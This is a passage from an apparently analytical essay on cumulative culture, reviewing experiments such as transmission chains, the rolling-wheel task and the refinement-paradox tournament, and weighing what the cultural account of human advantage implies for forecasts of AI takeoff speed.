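Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that researchers should stop treating cumulative culture as what sets humans apart. In their view, other species have it too, and human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, meaning it can keep growing without a natural limit. Pigeons can improve a route home only until they find the best one, but a metal blade can lead to a lathe, which people can use to make parts for machines that nobody had imagined when the blade was made.

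The proposal fits the animal results better than the older claim does, but it is hard to test by experiment. A box with only two or three stages cannot show whether an animal would continue past the last one. The proposal also describes human culture without explaining it, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether language, reasoning or more accurate copying makes open-endedness possible.

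### Chains of people

Experiments on people often use transmission chains, in which each person sees the work of the one before. Zwirner and Thornton asked 190 people to build baskets that would carry as much rice as possible, using any of 13 materials. Most worked in chains of six. In some chains, people watched their predecessors build. In others, earlier builders could give spoken advice. In the rest, newcomers saw only the finished baskets and learned how much rice each had carried. Copying from a finished product is called emulation. Another ten people worked alone and built six baskets each.

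The emulation chains improved about as much as the imitation and teaching chains, which suggests that accumulation does not require faithful imitation or teaching. They improved even though people in them changed materials more often from one basket to the next, especially when the previous basket had performed badly. Zwirner and Thornton conclude that people can work backwards from an object to how someone made it, which takes causal reasoning. Teaching did make the baskets sturdier. Only one of the 50 later baskets in the teaching chains broke, compared with 14 in the emulation chains and 10 in the imitation chains.

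The people working alone improved too, and their results did not differ significantly from those of the chains. The experiment therefore does not show that six people in succession can achieve more than one person with six attempts. Many chain experiments do not make this comparison, because they give a lone worker only as much time as one member of a chain. Critics say the lone worker should get as much time as the whole chain.

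In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) reply that equal time would not make the comparison fair either. A lone worker gets faster with practice and remembers every failed attempt, while a newcomer to a chain has to spend time learning and sees only part of what others have tried. But a lone worker may also get bored. They add that sessions this short cannot test whether culture produces things that one person could not achieve in a lifetime. This is a serious limitation because cumulative culture is usually defined as producing such things.

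Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, tested what people gain from seeing others' designs. Participants designed virtual arrowheads by adjusting features such as length and thickness. In the later rounds, some could look at designs that had done better than their own, some only at designs that had done worse, and some had no help. In the second round, those who saw better designs averaged 822 points out of a possible 1,000, compared with 626 for people without help. Those who saw worse designs averaged 638, not significantly more than people without help.

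The failures contained useful information. In a simulation of the same task, a program that moved its design away from the poor ones could beat a program that learned alone, at least in the final round. People looked at the failures for as long as others looked at the successes, but gained little from them. People can copy a better arrowhead without knowing why it is better, but to learn from a worse one they have to infer what to change.

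### Making a wheel faster

The best-known laboratory test of copying without understanding uses a wheel that rolls down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel has four spokes, each with a weight that slides in or out. The wheel gains speed more easily if the weights are close to the hub, and it starts faster if they are arranged unevenly so that its centre of mass begins high up.

Maxime Derex and colleagues ran the experiment with students in Lille and published it in 2019. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of 154. The average score on the prediction test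 stayed at about four and a half out of ten.

Students in another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels did not improve any faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor tended to understand that factor better and the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

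These findings fit premise 2 well, but the test of understanding had a flaw. For each pair of wheels, students could answer that there was no difference, which was always wrong. A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak suspected that students who were guessing had often chosen this answer, and that their guesses had hidden a real gain in understanding. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team rebuilt the wheel, removed that answer, wrote longer tests and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

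Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheel speed rose again, but scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheel. The researchers also graded the theories that people wrote for their successors. These improved over the first four generations, and people with faster wheels tended to write better ones. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

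The later versions cast doubt on the claim that people learned nothing about the wheel, but they do not show that understanding made the wheel faster. Someone late in a chain inherits settings with the weights near the hub, and can write a good theory just by describing them. Fast wheels would then lead to good theories, and the two would be correlated even if understanding had no effect on speed. A better test would give some chains more understanding than others and measure which improved faster. The written theories in Lille came closest to this, but too few were correct to show much about the effect of a good explanation.

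Each weight has 12 possible positions, which gives 20,736 possible settings, but a chain has only 25 attempts. The Lille students concentrated on settings that tended to give the wheel a fast start, so they must have had useful hunches before they began. Such hunches save a lot of trial and error, even when the person cannot explain them.

Osiurak's team gives this kind of thinking a larger role. They use "technical reasoning" to mean an individual's ability to work out how physical objects behave, often without putting it into words. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people reconstruct a technique by reasoning instead of storing an exact copy, so different people tend to arrive at similar good solutions even from imperfect information. This could explain how people in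 the emulation chains improved their baskets without seeing anyone build one. Brain imaging offers some indirect support. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* reports that brain areas involved in technical reasoning are active when people watch someone making a tool. Copying and reasoning may therefore often happen together, although activity in a brain area does not show how much it helped the learner.

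In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd accept that people reason in complex ways, but argue that acquiring a skill by reasoning alone would take too much time and energy. Put this way, the disagreement is mostly about how much copying and reasoning each contribute. Three versions of the wheel experiment have not settled this, and a task with only two relevant factors may be a poor guide to a bow, which has many more.

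None of the wheel experiments changed the track halfway through, and understanding might matter most when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that a person who copies a technique without knowing why it works can keep succeeding only while the situation stays the same. If the usual materials run out, she needs to know which of their properties mattered. An experimenter could test this by giving established chains a steeper track or a heavier wheel, then comparing people who had inherited an accurate explanation with those who had inherited only the settings.

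### When copying without question pays

Someone who copies a good technique benefits from it without spending time improving it. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, explored the consequences through a computer tournament with €25,000 in prize money. Each of the 51 entries was a set of rules for simulated individuals living in populations of 100. In every round, an individual could learn a new behaviour by itself, copy someone else's, improve one it already knew, or use one to earn a payoff. It therefore earned nothing in rounds it spent learning, copying or improving. Individuals that earned more had more offspring, which inherited their rules.

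An example with invented numbers shows why improvement was a risky choice. Suppose an individual lives for 50 rounds, a basic technique earns 20 a round, and ten rounds of improvement raise this to 60. Someone who spends one round learning the technique and ten improving it can use it for the remaining 39 rounds and earn 2,340. Someone who copies the basic technique and never improves it earns only 980. But once the improved technique is common, a newcomer can copy it in one round and earn 2,940. Improving a technique is therefore worthwhile when everyone's techniques are poor, but less rewarding than copying once good ones are common.

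In the tournament, entries that spent many rounds improving their behaviour generally did badly, although everyone in a population benefited when someone did so. Miu and colleagues call this the refinement paradox. It resembles Rogers's paradox in that copiers benefit from information they did nothing to produce. The four best entries all improved techniques, but only under restricted conditions. The winner stopped when it estimated that the techniques around it were already highly refined, and then behaved much like a simple copier. Miu and colleagues also tested a rule that copied once and never learned again. It lost to the more selective improvers when techniques were crude, but could displace them when techniques were advanced.

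This gives a reason why cumulative culture might be rare, since a species has to get through an early stage in which trying to improve a technique is worthwhile only for individuals that can judge when to try. This also suggests why people so often copy without asking for reasons, because most people live among techniques they could not easily improve.

The result depends on some generous assumptions. In the simulation, attempts to improve a technique always succeeded, whereas real inventors often make things worse. When the environment changed, a technique kept all the improvements that individuals had made to it, which favours blind copying because copiers never had to adapt an old design to new conditions. The simulation also left out combining two techniques into a new one, which may be a major source of human invention. The people who wrote the strategies knew how the simulation worked,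 so the tournament shows which strategies would succeed under its assumptions, not how anyone actually learns.

### What the experiments mean for premises 1 and 2

The experiments give unequal support to premise 1, about transmission, and premise 2, about trial and error.

| Experiment | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test battery for apes and children | Moderate support | No bearing |
| Chimpanzee number memory | Little bearing | No bearing |
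| Three-stage puzzle box | Moderate support | No bearing |
| Bumblebee and chimpanzee boxes | Some evidence against a simple version based on copying alone | No bearing, since humans devised the solutions |
| Baskets | Little support, since people working alone improved too | Some evidence against, since people reasoned from finished baskets |
| Arrowheads | Support for the value of copying success | Weak support |
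| Wheel, Lille version | Weak support | Support, weakened by the flawed test |
| Wheel, Lyon and Gothenburg versions | Weak support | Some evidence against, since understanding rose with speed |
| Refinement tournament | Support in theory | Little bearing, since improvement could stand for either process |

Premise 1 is stronger if it refers to more than copying. Bees can copy a solution they did not find, and dogs can follow human cues, but neither builds up a technology. People also have to produce improvements worth copying, and the experiments do not establish how much that depends on individual intelligence. The evidence supports a modest version of premise 2, that people can improve a device over several generations without fully understanding it. It does not show that reasoning contributed less than trial and error, because even in the Lille experiment people's hunches guided which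 settings they tried.

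## What it would mean for the human advantage to be mainly cultural

According to premise 1, the human advantage over other animals rests mainly on transmitted behaviour. Hardly anyone in the debate thinks culture could work without a capable brain to learn it, or that an untaught brain would get far. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes to the advantage, and the answer depends on what they are comparing.

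### Dividing the credit

If achievement depends on brain and culture in the way a rectangle's area depends on its width and length, it can't be divided into a share due to each. A rectangle 3 metres wide and 100 metres long has an area of 300 square metres, and none of those square metres comes from the width or the length alone.

The difficulty remains when we compare two rectangles. Suppose achievement is brain times culture, an ape has a brain of 1 and a culture of 1, and a modern person has a brain of 3 and a culture of 100. The ape achieves 1 and the person 300, a difference of 299. If the brain grows first, it adds only 2, less than one per cent of the difference, and culture adds the rest. If culture grows first, it raises achievement from 1 to 100, and the brain then adds 200, about two thirds of the difference, even though the starting and end points are the same.

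Calling the human advantage "mainly" cultural could reasonably mean that culture grew more than the brain did, for example a hundredfold compared with threefold. That comparison requires a scale for each, and nobody has a unit of reasoning ability that would make "threefold" exact.

The word has a clearer meaning when one factor stays the same. Romans and modern Europeans presumably had similar brains, so the difference between Roman and modern medicine is almost entirely cultural. Two students who attend the same lectures have much the same culture available to them, so culture explains less of the difference between their results. Premise 1 could therefore be an answer to any of three questions:

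- What changed when humans diverged from apes?
- What would a person lose by growing up without culture?
- What does extra individual intelligence add once the culture is in place?

The last question matters most for AI. If premise 3 is right, a model trained on human records already has much of the stock, and developers go on to improve its ability to use that stock. Answering the other two questions cannot settle this one, as a small extension of the example shows. Suppose a brain of 3 is enough to learn everything a culture offers, and anything above 3 adds nothing.

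| | Brain | Culture | Achievement, no cap | Achievement, brain capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person without culture | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary adult | 3 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Abler adult | 4 | 100 | 400 | 300 |

The two rules make the same predictions about apes, desert islanders and ordinary adults, so no amount of evidence about these groups could show which rule is right. Their predictions differ only for people who have more ability than ordinary adults but share the same culture.

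### Growing up without culture

Researchers can't ethically deprive children of culture, but some children have grown up without part of it. In Bucharest, Charles Nelson and colleagues studied 136 young children in institutions for the abandoned and randomly assigned half to foster families. At four and a half, the children assigned to institutions had an average IQ of 73, compared with 81 for those assigned to foster care and 109 for local children who had always lived with their families. Because the assignment was random, the fostered children's lead over those in institutions is unlikely to reflect earlier differences. But the children in institutions still heard Romanian and ate with spoons. They mostly lacked attention, so the study measures the harm of neglect more than the loss of culture.

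Some deaf adults in Nicaragua grew up in hearing families, never learned a sign language, and communicate with gestures of their own. They have jobs and use money, but they never learned number words. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues asked four of them to lay out as many objects as there were in another set. They were reliable up to three but often slightly wrong with larger sets. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school did not have this difficulty. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that exact counting, which most adults take for common sense, depends on number words learned from other people.

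Much of what a person would lose without culture is more ordinary knowledge that would take too long to gather alone. Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, observes that an attentive person could discover any single fact that foragers know about local plants, but could never discover them all. Suppose it takes a week to work out the uses of one plant and an hour to learn them from an aunt. A thousand plants would then take about 19 years alone, but only about four months of eight-hour days with the aunt. Sterelny adds that foragers depend on skills as well as recipes. No list of instructions would enable a tracker to interpret combinations of tracks she has never seen before. That takes years of practice among people who already know how.

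The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people also owe some of their ways of thinking to culture. Reading is the clearest example, because literate adults have a brain area that specialises in print even though writing is too recent for a reading instinct to have evolved. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking also develop largely through social experience. In her view, the inborn differences between humans and apes are modest and include a more tolerant temperament, more interest in faces and voices, and stronger general powers of learning and self-control. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes a wider family of theories that also begin with an ape-like mind and a few small changes.

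The evidence for this view varies by ability. A famous 1977 study reported that newborn babies copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, which would make imitation inborn. But in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly in their first nine weeks and found no sign of imitation.

Understanding other minds also seems to depend partly on learning. From the late 1970s, new schools in Managua brought together large numbers of Nicaragua's deaf children, who created a shared sign language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the earliest signers, by then adults, had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. They often failed to predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Younger signers had more of these signs and did better. Two years later, the older signers had learned some of the signs, and their predictions had improved too.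 Language itself is a harder case for Heyes, because the Nicaraguan children developed a grammar that nobody had taught them.

Schooling provides evidence from whole populations. During the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with some districts changing earlier than others. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway used this difference to estimate that each additional year raised young men's IQ by 3.7 points. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found gains of about one to five points per year of schooling, depending on the method. These studies are good evidence that schooling improves test scores, but not that it makes people better at thinking in general. In an earlier study of older Scots, Ritchie and colleagues found that education was linked to better results on particular kinds of test, but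 not to the general ability common to all the tests.

IQ is the usual measure of individual ability, but part of a person's score comes from school, which makes it harder to separate the effects of brain and culture.

### Apes in human homes and infants on an island

If any brain could make full use of human culture, an ape raised in a human home should gain most of the human advantage. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son, and for nine months they treated the two alike. Gua was ahead of the boy in some practical skills, such as drinking from a glass, but she never learned to speak.

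Kanzi, a bonobo at a research centre in Georgia, did much better. As an infant he learned to use symbols on a keyboard while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported in 1993 that he responded correctly to 72 per cent of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. Archaeologists taught him to strike sharp flakes from a stone, although he often preferred to throw the stone at a hard floor.

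A human upbringing can improve an ape's performance a good deal, but no ape has learned what a child learns at primary school. Apes lack some of the ability to absorb culture, and that ability is part of what changed when humans diverged from them.

The desert-island child from the start of the argument is alone, so the example doesn't show how humans and apes would differ over generations. Suppose instead that several dozen infants grow up together on an island, where machines feed them but never speak. As adults, they would have few tools and would probably do little better than apes on many practical problems. But their descendants might have a language within a few generations and respectable technology within thousands of years, whereas the descendants of chimpanzees in the same situation would presumably still live as chimpanzees do now.

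The Nicaraguan signers are the nearest real case. Senghas and colleagues (2004) asked people to describe a cartoon in which a character rolls down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans made one gesture that combined the rolling and the descent, and so did most of the oldest signers. Younger signers usually made two separate signs in a row, which they could reuse in other sentences. In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) cites this work as evidence that people can develop a language without a long-established community to learn it from, whereas apes depend on human teachers. But the signers lived in a modern city and already knew from the people around them that others communicate, so they started with more than the infants on the island would.

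This makes the history of the human advantage hard to describe as either biological or cultural. A small inborn difference can produce a large cultural one if it affects how fast the stock grows. Suppose one population adds 3 per cent to its stock in each generation, and a slightly more inventive one adds 4 per cent. After 100 generations, the first has about 19 times its original stock and the second about 50 times. The two populations would then have similar brains but very different cultures. The immediate cause of the gap would be cultural, but it would have grown out of the slight difference in inventiveness.

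### Two accounts of how brains and culture evolved

Pinker starts from the fact that most food comes from living things with defences against being eaten. Animals run or hide, and plants contain poisons. A predator normally overcomes these defences by evolving better weapons over many generations. People can do so within a lifetime, by reasoning about causes and working together, and their prey cannot evolve fast enough to respond. Pinker calls this way of life the cognitive niche, a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

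One of Pinker's examples is how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognise an active burrow by a cloud of insects at its mouth. They fill it with smoke from burning termite nests, watch where the smoke comes out, and block those exits with earth. Once, after digging had repeatedly failed, a hunter pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it so the others could hear where it was. He then laid the vine along the ground to mark where to dig, and they found the animal on the first try. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest, so he does not deny the importance of culture.

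Pinker argues that know-how, language and cooperation evolved together because each makes the others more valuable. A person who knows how to find armadillos can eat better. If they can also talk, they can trade that knowledge for a favour, which is worth doing only if other people return favours. Whiten and Erdal, in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, call the older explanation based on intelligence and technology "compelling, yet insufficient". They give more weight to cooperation, equality, culture and understanding other minds. Pinker includes cooperation too, so the two accounts differ largely in emphasis.

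*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) proposes that natural selection favoured larger brains because they could hold more useful knowledge, whether their owners worked it out or copied it. In the paper's simulation, a larger brain makes an individual less likely to survive because it uses more energy, but the knowledge it holds can make up for this. Individuals learn alone or copy a parent, and some later copy better-informed members of the older generation. Brain size and the tendency to copy both evolve. When copying preserves knowledge well, the population's knowledge grows, which favours larger brains and more copying, and these increase its knowledge further.

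Muthukrishna and colleagues count culture as cumulative when an average individual learning alone would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the group's average knowledge. If lone learners reached 7 units of knowledge on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the group would need an average of about 9.2. Few of the simulated species met this threshold. When the simulation began with individuals that learned only by themselves, cumulative culture usually required almost perfect copying. It also helped if individuals were fairly good at learning alone, because copiers need something worth copying, but if they were too good at it, copying was less likely to spread.

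*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) describes a separate simulation in which brains and culture could also drive each other's growth. Such models show that a process is possible under certain assumptions, but not that it happened.

The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues assumes that a larger brain is always better at learning alone, even if it evolved because it was useful for copying. This assumption matters a great deal for premise 1, because if real brains are like this, culture could have been the main cause of human brain growth and still have left people far better than apes at solving problems alone. The cultural brain hypothesis therefore gives no reason to think that individual intelligence is unimportant.

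### When tools became complex and when brains grew

Archaeology can help show which came first. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make different stone tools and compared them with what seems possible without cumulative culture. They estimated that baseline from the tools of other primates, the attempts of inexperienced people and random flaking. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), the baseline cases took 1 to 6 steps, and the earliest stone tools fell within that range. Tools took 4 to 7 steps between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 after that.

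Toolmaking plausibly started at a low level. *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports that capuchin monkeys in Brazil accidentally produce sharp flakes like those of early human ancestors when they crack nuts with stones.

Hominin brains had grown a great deal before 600,000 years ago. Australopithecines had brains of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, about a third of the modern average, and those of *Homo erectus* were often around twice that size. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, links the larger brain of *Homo erectus* from about two million years ago with smaller teeth, a smaller gut and probably a better diet. If cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago, it cannot have caused this earlier growth. Simple tools and ordinary social learning might have caused it, because a sharp flake gave its users more meat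 even if anyone could reinvent it.

The date is best treated as the latest possible one. Stone survives far better than wood, hide or knowledge of how to track antelope, so older traditions may have left no trace. Colagè and d’Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, note that even some present-day African foragers may leave little lasting evidence of their symbolic culture. The comparison with inexperienced people also sets a demanding standard, because they had modern brains. A five-step tool that a modern beginner could reinvent might have been beyond any individual *Homo erectus*, in which case it was already a product of cumulative culture.

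Colagè and d'Errico ask how people would have had to pass on each of 103 Stone Age practices. They conclude that people were deliberately explaining things to one another at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for the emergence of modern language. Their timeline fits a late growth in technology, but they had to infer the teaching from the objects, so it is not independent evidence of how people learned.

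The timing counts against the idea that cumulative culture alone enlarged an otherwise ape-like brain. But Muthukrishna and colleagues accept that competition, cooperation or individual learning may have enlarged the brain before cumulative culture took off, so the timing doesn't decide between them and Pinker. Key describes a similar problem with hands, where a stronger grip could have made heavier tools possible, or using heavier tools could have favoured a stronger grip.

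### What extra intelligence adds

Comparing people of different ability within one culture gives more direct evidence about the value of additional intelligence. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which used the mathematics section of the SAT, a university entrance test, to find gifted American children by age 13. Because the test was meant for much older students, it could separate children who would all have scored near the maximum on an ordinary school test.

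In 2008, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 of these children, all from the top one per cent in ability, who had been followed for more than 25 years. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have obtained a patent or published a scientific paper. This is evidence that greater ability continues to help, at least within the range they studied. An ordinary doctoral student is already intelligent enough to learn what a university teaches, yet more able students with the same qualification went on to produce more.

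The comparison has weaknesses. A high score may bring a child better teachers, more encouragement and a place at a better university, and two people with doctorates have not necessarily had the same education. Success in science also depends partly on publishing first. If an abler researcher publishes a result a month before her rival would have, she adds a whole paper to her record, but humanity gets the result only a month sooner. Extra intelligence therefore probably contributes less to shared knowledge than to a researcher's career.

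The value of additional intelligence also depends on what the culture offers. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, could not understand why people who lived by foraging had brains capable of philosophy and advanced mathematics. Pinker replies that the abilities people evolved for dealing with objects and with one another can be applied to abstract subjects by analogy. If so, a talent for mathematics was of little use to foragers before there was any mathematics to learn, and is far more useful today. The uncapped rule works the same way, since one extra unit of brain adds 1 when culture is 1 and 100 when culture is 100. A larger cultural inheritance would then make additional intelligence more valuable, even though culture explains why modern people achieve so much more than their ancestors.

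Neither rule will hold for every task. Greater intelligence helps a cook little when she follows an established recipe for manioc, because the recipe already works and changing it is dangerous. But it may help a chemist a great deal when she chooses which of a thousand possible experiments to do first. An AI model trained on human records is more like the gifted students than the infants on the island, because it starts with the culture in place. However, the students' scores cover only the range of human ability, so they cannot show whether gains continue beyond the most able people.

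## What the cultural account implies for AI forecasts

People who accept premise 1 have used it to support conflicting forecasts. Some conclude that highly intelligent machines would be less dangerous than they sound, some that AI will improve without a sudden jump, and some that it will learn much faster than people ever could. All of them credit culture with most of the human advantage, so they must disagree because of their other assumptions, which are mostly about machines.

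### Intelligence without culture

The philosopher Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, gives the most reassuring forecast. He accepts that machines may become much more intelligent than people this century, but doubts that our fate would then depend on them as the fate of gorillas depends on us. He thinks that culture explains human success, and that people's own problem-solving is not much more impressive than a gorilla's or a baboon's. He traces the fear of machines to the intuition that ingenuity explains our success, which would make a more ingenious machine more successful still. He calls this the Martian intuition, after the film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives by scientific ingenuity.

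Levy supports this with an experiment on copying. An adult used a rake to pull in sweets, holding it tines down so that many slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, while children tended to copy the adult's worse method. Levy infers that copying local practice generally works better than applying intelligence. The experiment can't support such a general conclusion, since children may copy an odd method because they think it's a game.

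The forecast also assumes that advanced machines would rely on processing power and have no culture to draw on. This was natural in 2016, but it does not fit large language models, which start from human records. Levy did consider machines that could read our digitised journals, newspapers and novels, and conceded that they would have greater intellectual powers than people if the world stopped changing. He thought this unlikely, because in a changing world somebody has to keep adding to these records.

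Models are now ordinarily trained on the stock of accumulated human knowledge. The need to keep adding to that stock protects people only if machines cannot add to it themselves, and he sees no obstacle in principle to machines developing a cumulative culture of their own. His reassurance therefore no longer follows from premise 1. Defending it now requires premises 4 and 5, which concern new information and how fast it arrives.

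Levy also makes an argument that applies even if machines overtake us. People tend to look for evidence that supports their own views. This is a fault in one person, but it can help a group, because members attack each other's ideas and the group examines more possibilities. He argues that machines would also benefit from disagreement, so they would have a reason to keep people alive, well and intellectually active. He admits that machines might simulate the disagreement instead, and that none of his arguments is decisive.

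The fallback argument that machines would have reason to value human disagreement does not limit what they could do. It is also weaker than it looks, because each additional human opinion would probably add less than the last. A machine might want only several thousand researchers for this purpose, so the argument offers little reassurance to everyone else. The point about diversity is more useful as a warning about AI itself, since a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

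### Learning that ends at death

Some AI researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many fields at once. They often cite human history as a precedent. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and people then went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of that time. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that this rapid progress happened but thinks its cause was specific to evolution.

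On his account, what an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies, and the next generation inherits only genes. Brains had always learned far faster than evolution, but almost none of the results lasted until humans began passing on some of what they had learned. This partly solved the problem without brains suddenly becoming much better at learning.

Pope illustrates the difference in speed by supposing that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. A generation is then about 631 million seconds, so a brain makes about 1.26 billion updates while evolution makes one. If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it still gains about 126,000 updates per generation, which Pope rounds to 100,000 times the speed of evolution.

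The multiplication is right, but it treats a brain update and a generation of natural selection as steps of similar size. A brain update may record where somebody left a cup, while a generation of selection tests a whole population's genetic variants against everything that can kill an animal or prevent it from breeding. Pope thinks the brain update is probably more informative, but he offers no measurement, and the one in 10,000 is also an assumption. Charles Perreault compared pots and houses with fossils and found that the objects changed only about fifty times faster per generation. Changes in shape are a poor measure of knowledge, so his figure need not match the result of the multiplication, but the two differ by a factor of about 2,500. The argument can still hold despite a large error, because even a fiftyfold increase in speed would look sudden on an evolutionary timescale.

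Pope says AI developers don't waste learning on anything like this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They do start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 per cent as much as the newest. Recovering everything that went into them would be a modest gain compared with what humans got from culture.

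The end of a conversation is a closer parallel to death. A language model may work out something new with a user, but its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so the next user starts without the discovery. The loss is only partial, because many products now save notes between conversations and developers can train later models on old transcripts. But nobody knows how much useful learning disappears this way, and a good way to keep it might produce a larger jump than this account allows.

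Critics also dispute the claim about animals. Young animals of many species learn from their parents, and beavers inherit dams that earlier generations built. Monkeys have neurons that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another monkey do it, which might help them learn by watching. If several ways to pass on learning had already evolved, and passing on more would have been so valuable, it is odd that other species did not do much more of it. Something else may have changed in humans, such as the appearance of symbolic language, the use of fire or trade between specialists. Critics conclude that we don't know what caused the human leap and so can't rule out a similar one in AI.

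The bumblebee and chimpanzee experiments support part of this criticism, because they show that some animals learn from others what they could not discover alone. But a young beaver that inherits a dam learns little from it about anything except dams. Animals may still have lost almost all of what they learned, and language may have been what finally let people keep much more. Language might have developed gradually, or it might have become far more useful once it passed some threshold. Pope concludes that we can infer nothing about the pace of AI from evolution if we understand the human leap and its cause is absent from AI. The criticism casts doubt on whether we understand the leap, but it provides no evidence that AI is about to make a similar one, so forecasters still have to look at AI systems themselves.

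He does not rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems might speed up AI research, or they might deliberately gather data that makes them more capable, for example by running rapid biological experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance. The second process is consistent with premise 5, that progress needs new experience, but it would be fast only if AI systems could gather that experience quickly.

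### What evolution was selecting for

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a different case for smooth AI progress, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argued that natural selection favoured chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, not for doing science, designing technology or accumulating culture. A simple change might therefore have made them much better at accumulating culture, even though evolution had not been selecting for that ability. When such a change did occur, progress was sudden because there had been no steady selection for it before. AI developers, by contrast, constantly try to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements as they go.

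Christiano's smooth takeoff is still fast. In the definition that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in 2021, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's argument into two claims and estimates the probability of each. It gives 50 per cent to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 per cent to the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI. The argument needs both claims, and if they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 per cent. The essay calls its estimates very rough and shifts its forecast only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

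Its first reason to doubt the first claim concerns copying accuracy. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure in a chain comes on average at the tenth copy. At 95 per cent it comes at the twentieth, and at 99 per cent at the hundredth. In general, the average is 1/(1 − p), where p is the chance of copying correctly. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore suddenly increase how much a population retains. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system doing a task with many steps, where one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Small gains in reliability could make the system useful for much longer tasks, even if its developers had improved it smoothly.

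The second claim depends on how observant developers are. According to the essay, AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in a book, and someone who had never seen cultural learning might not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. An overlooked idea can matter more if developers adopt it late, because they may have much more computing power by then. However, people can do the parts of a job that an AI system does badly. A wild ape has no such help, so a nearly complete set of abilities is worth more to an AI system than to an ape.

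Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the chimpanzee comparison does support a jump. He accepts that evolution and AI developers pursue different goals. But evolution got from an ape to a human with relatively few genetic changes, and humans could handle a huge range of new problems. Brains that had evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear power stations. He takes this as evidence that some small changes to a mind improve many abilities at once. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95 per cent of human brain technology but far less than 10 per cent of human impact. He therefore sees no reason to expect AI systems with 95 per cent of the necessary ideas to have even 10 per cent of AI's eventual impact.

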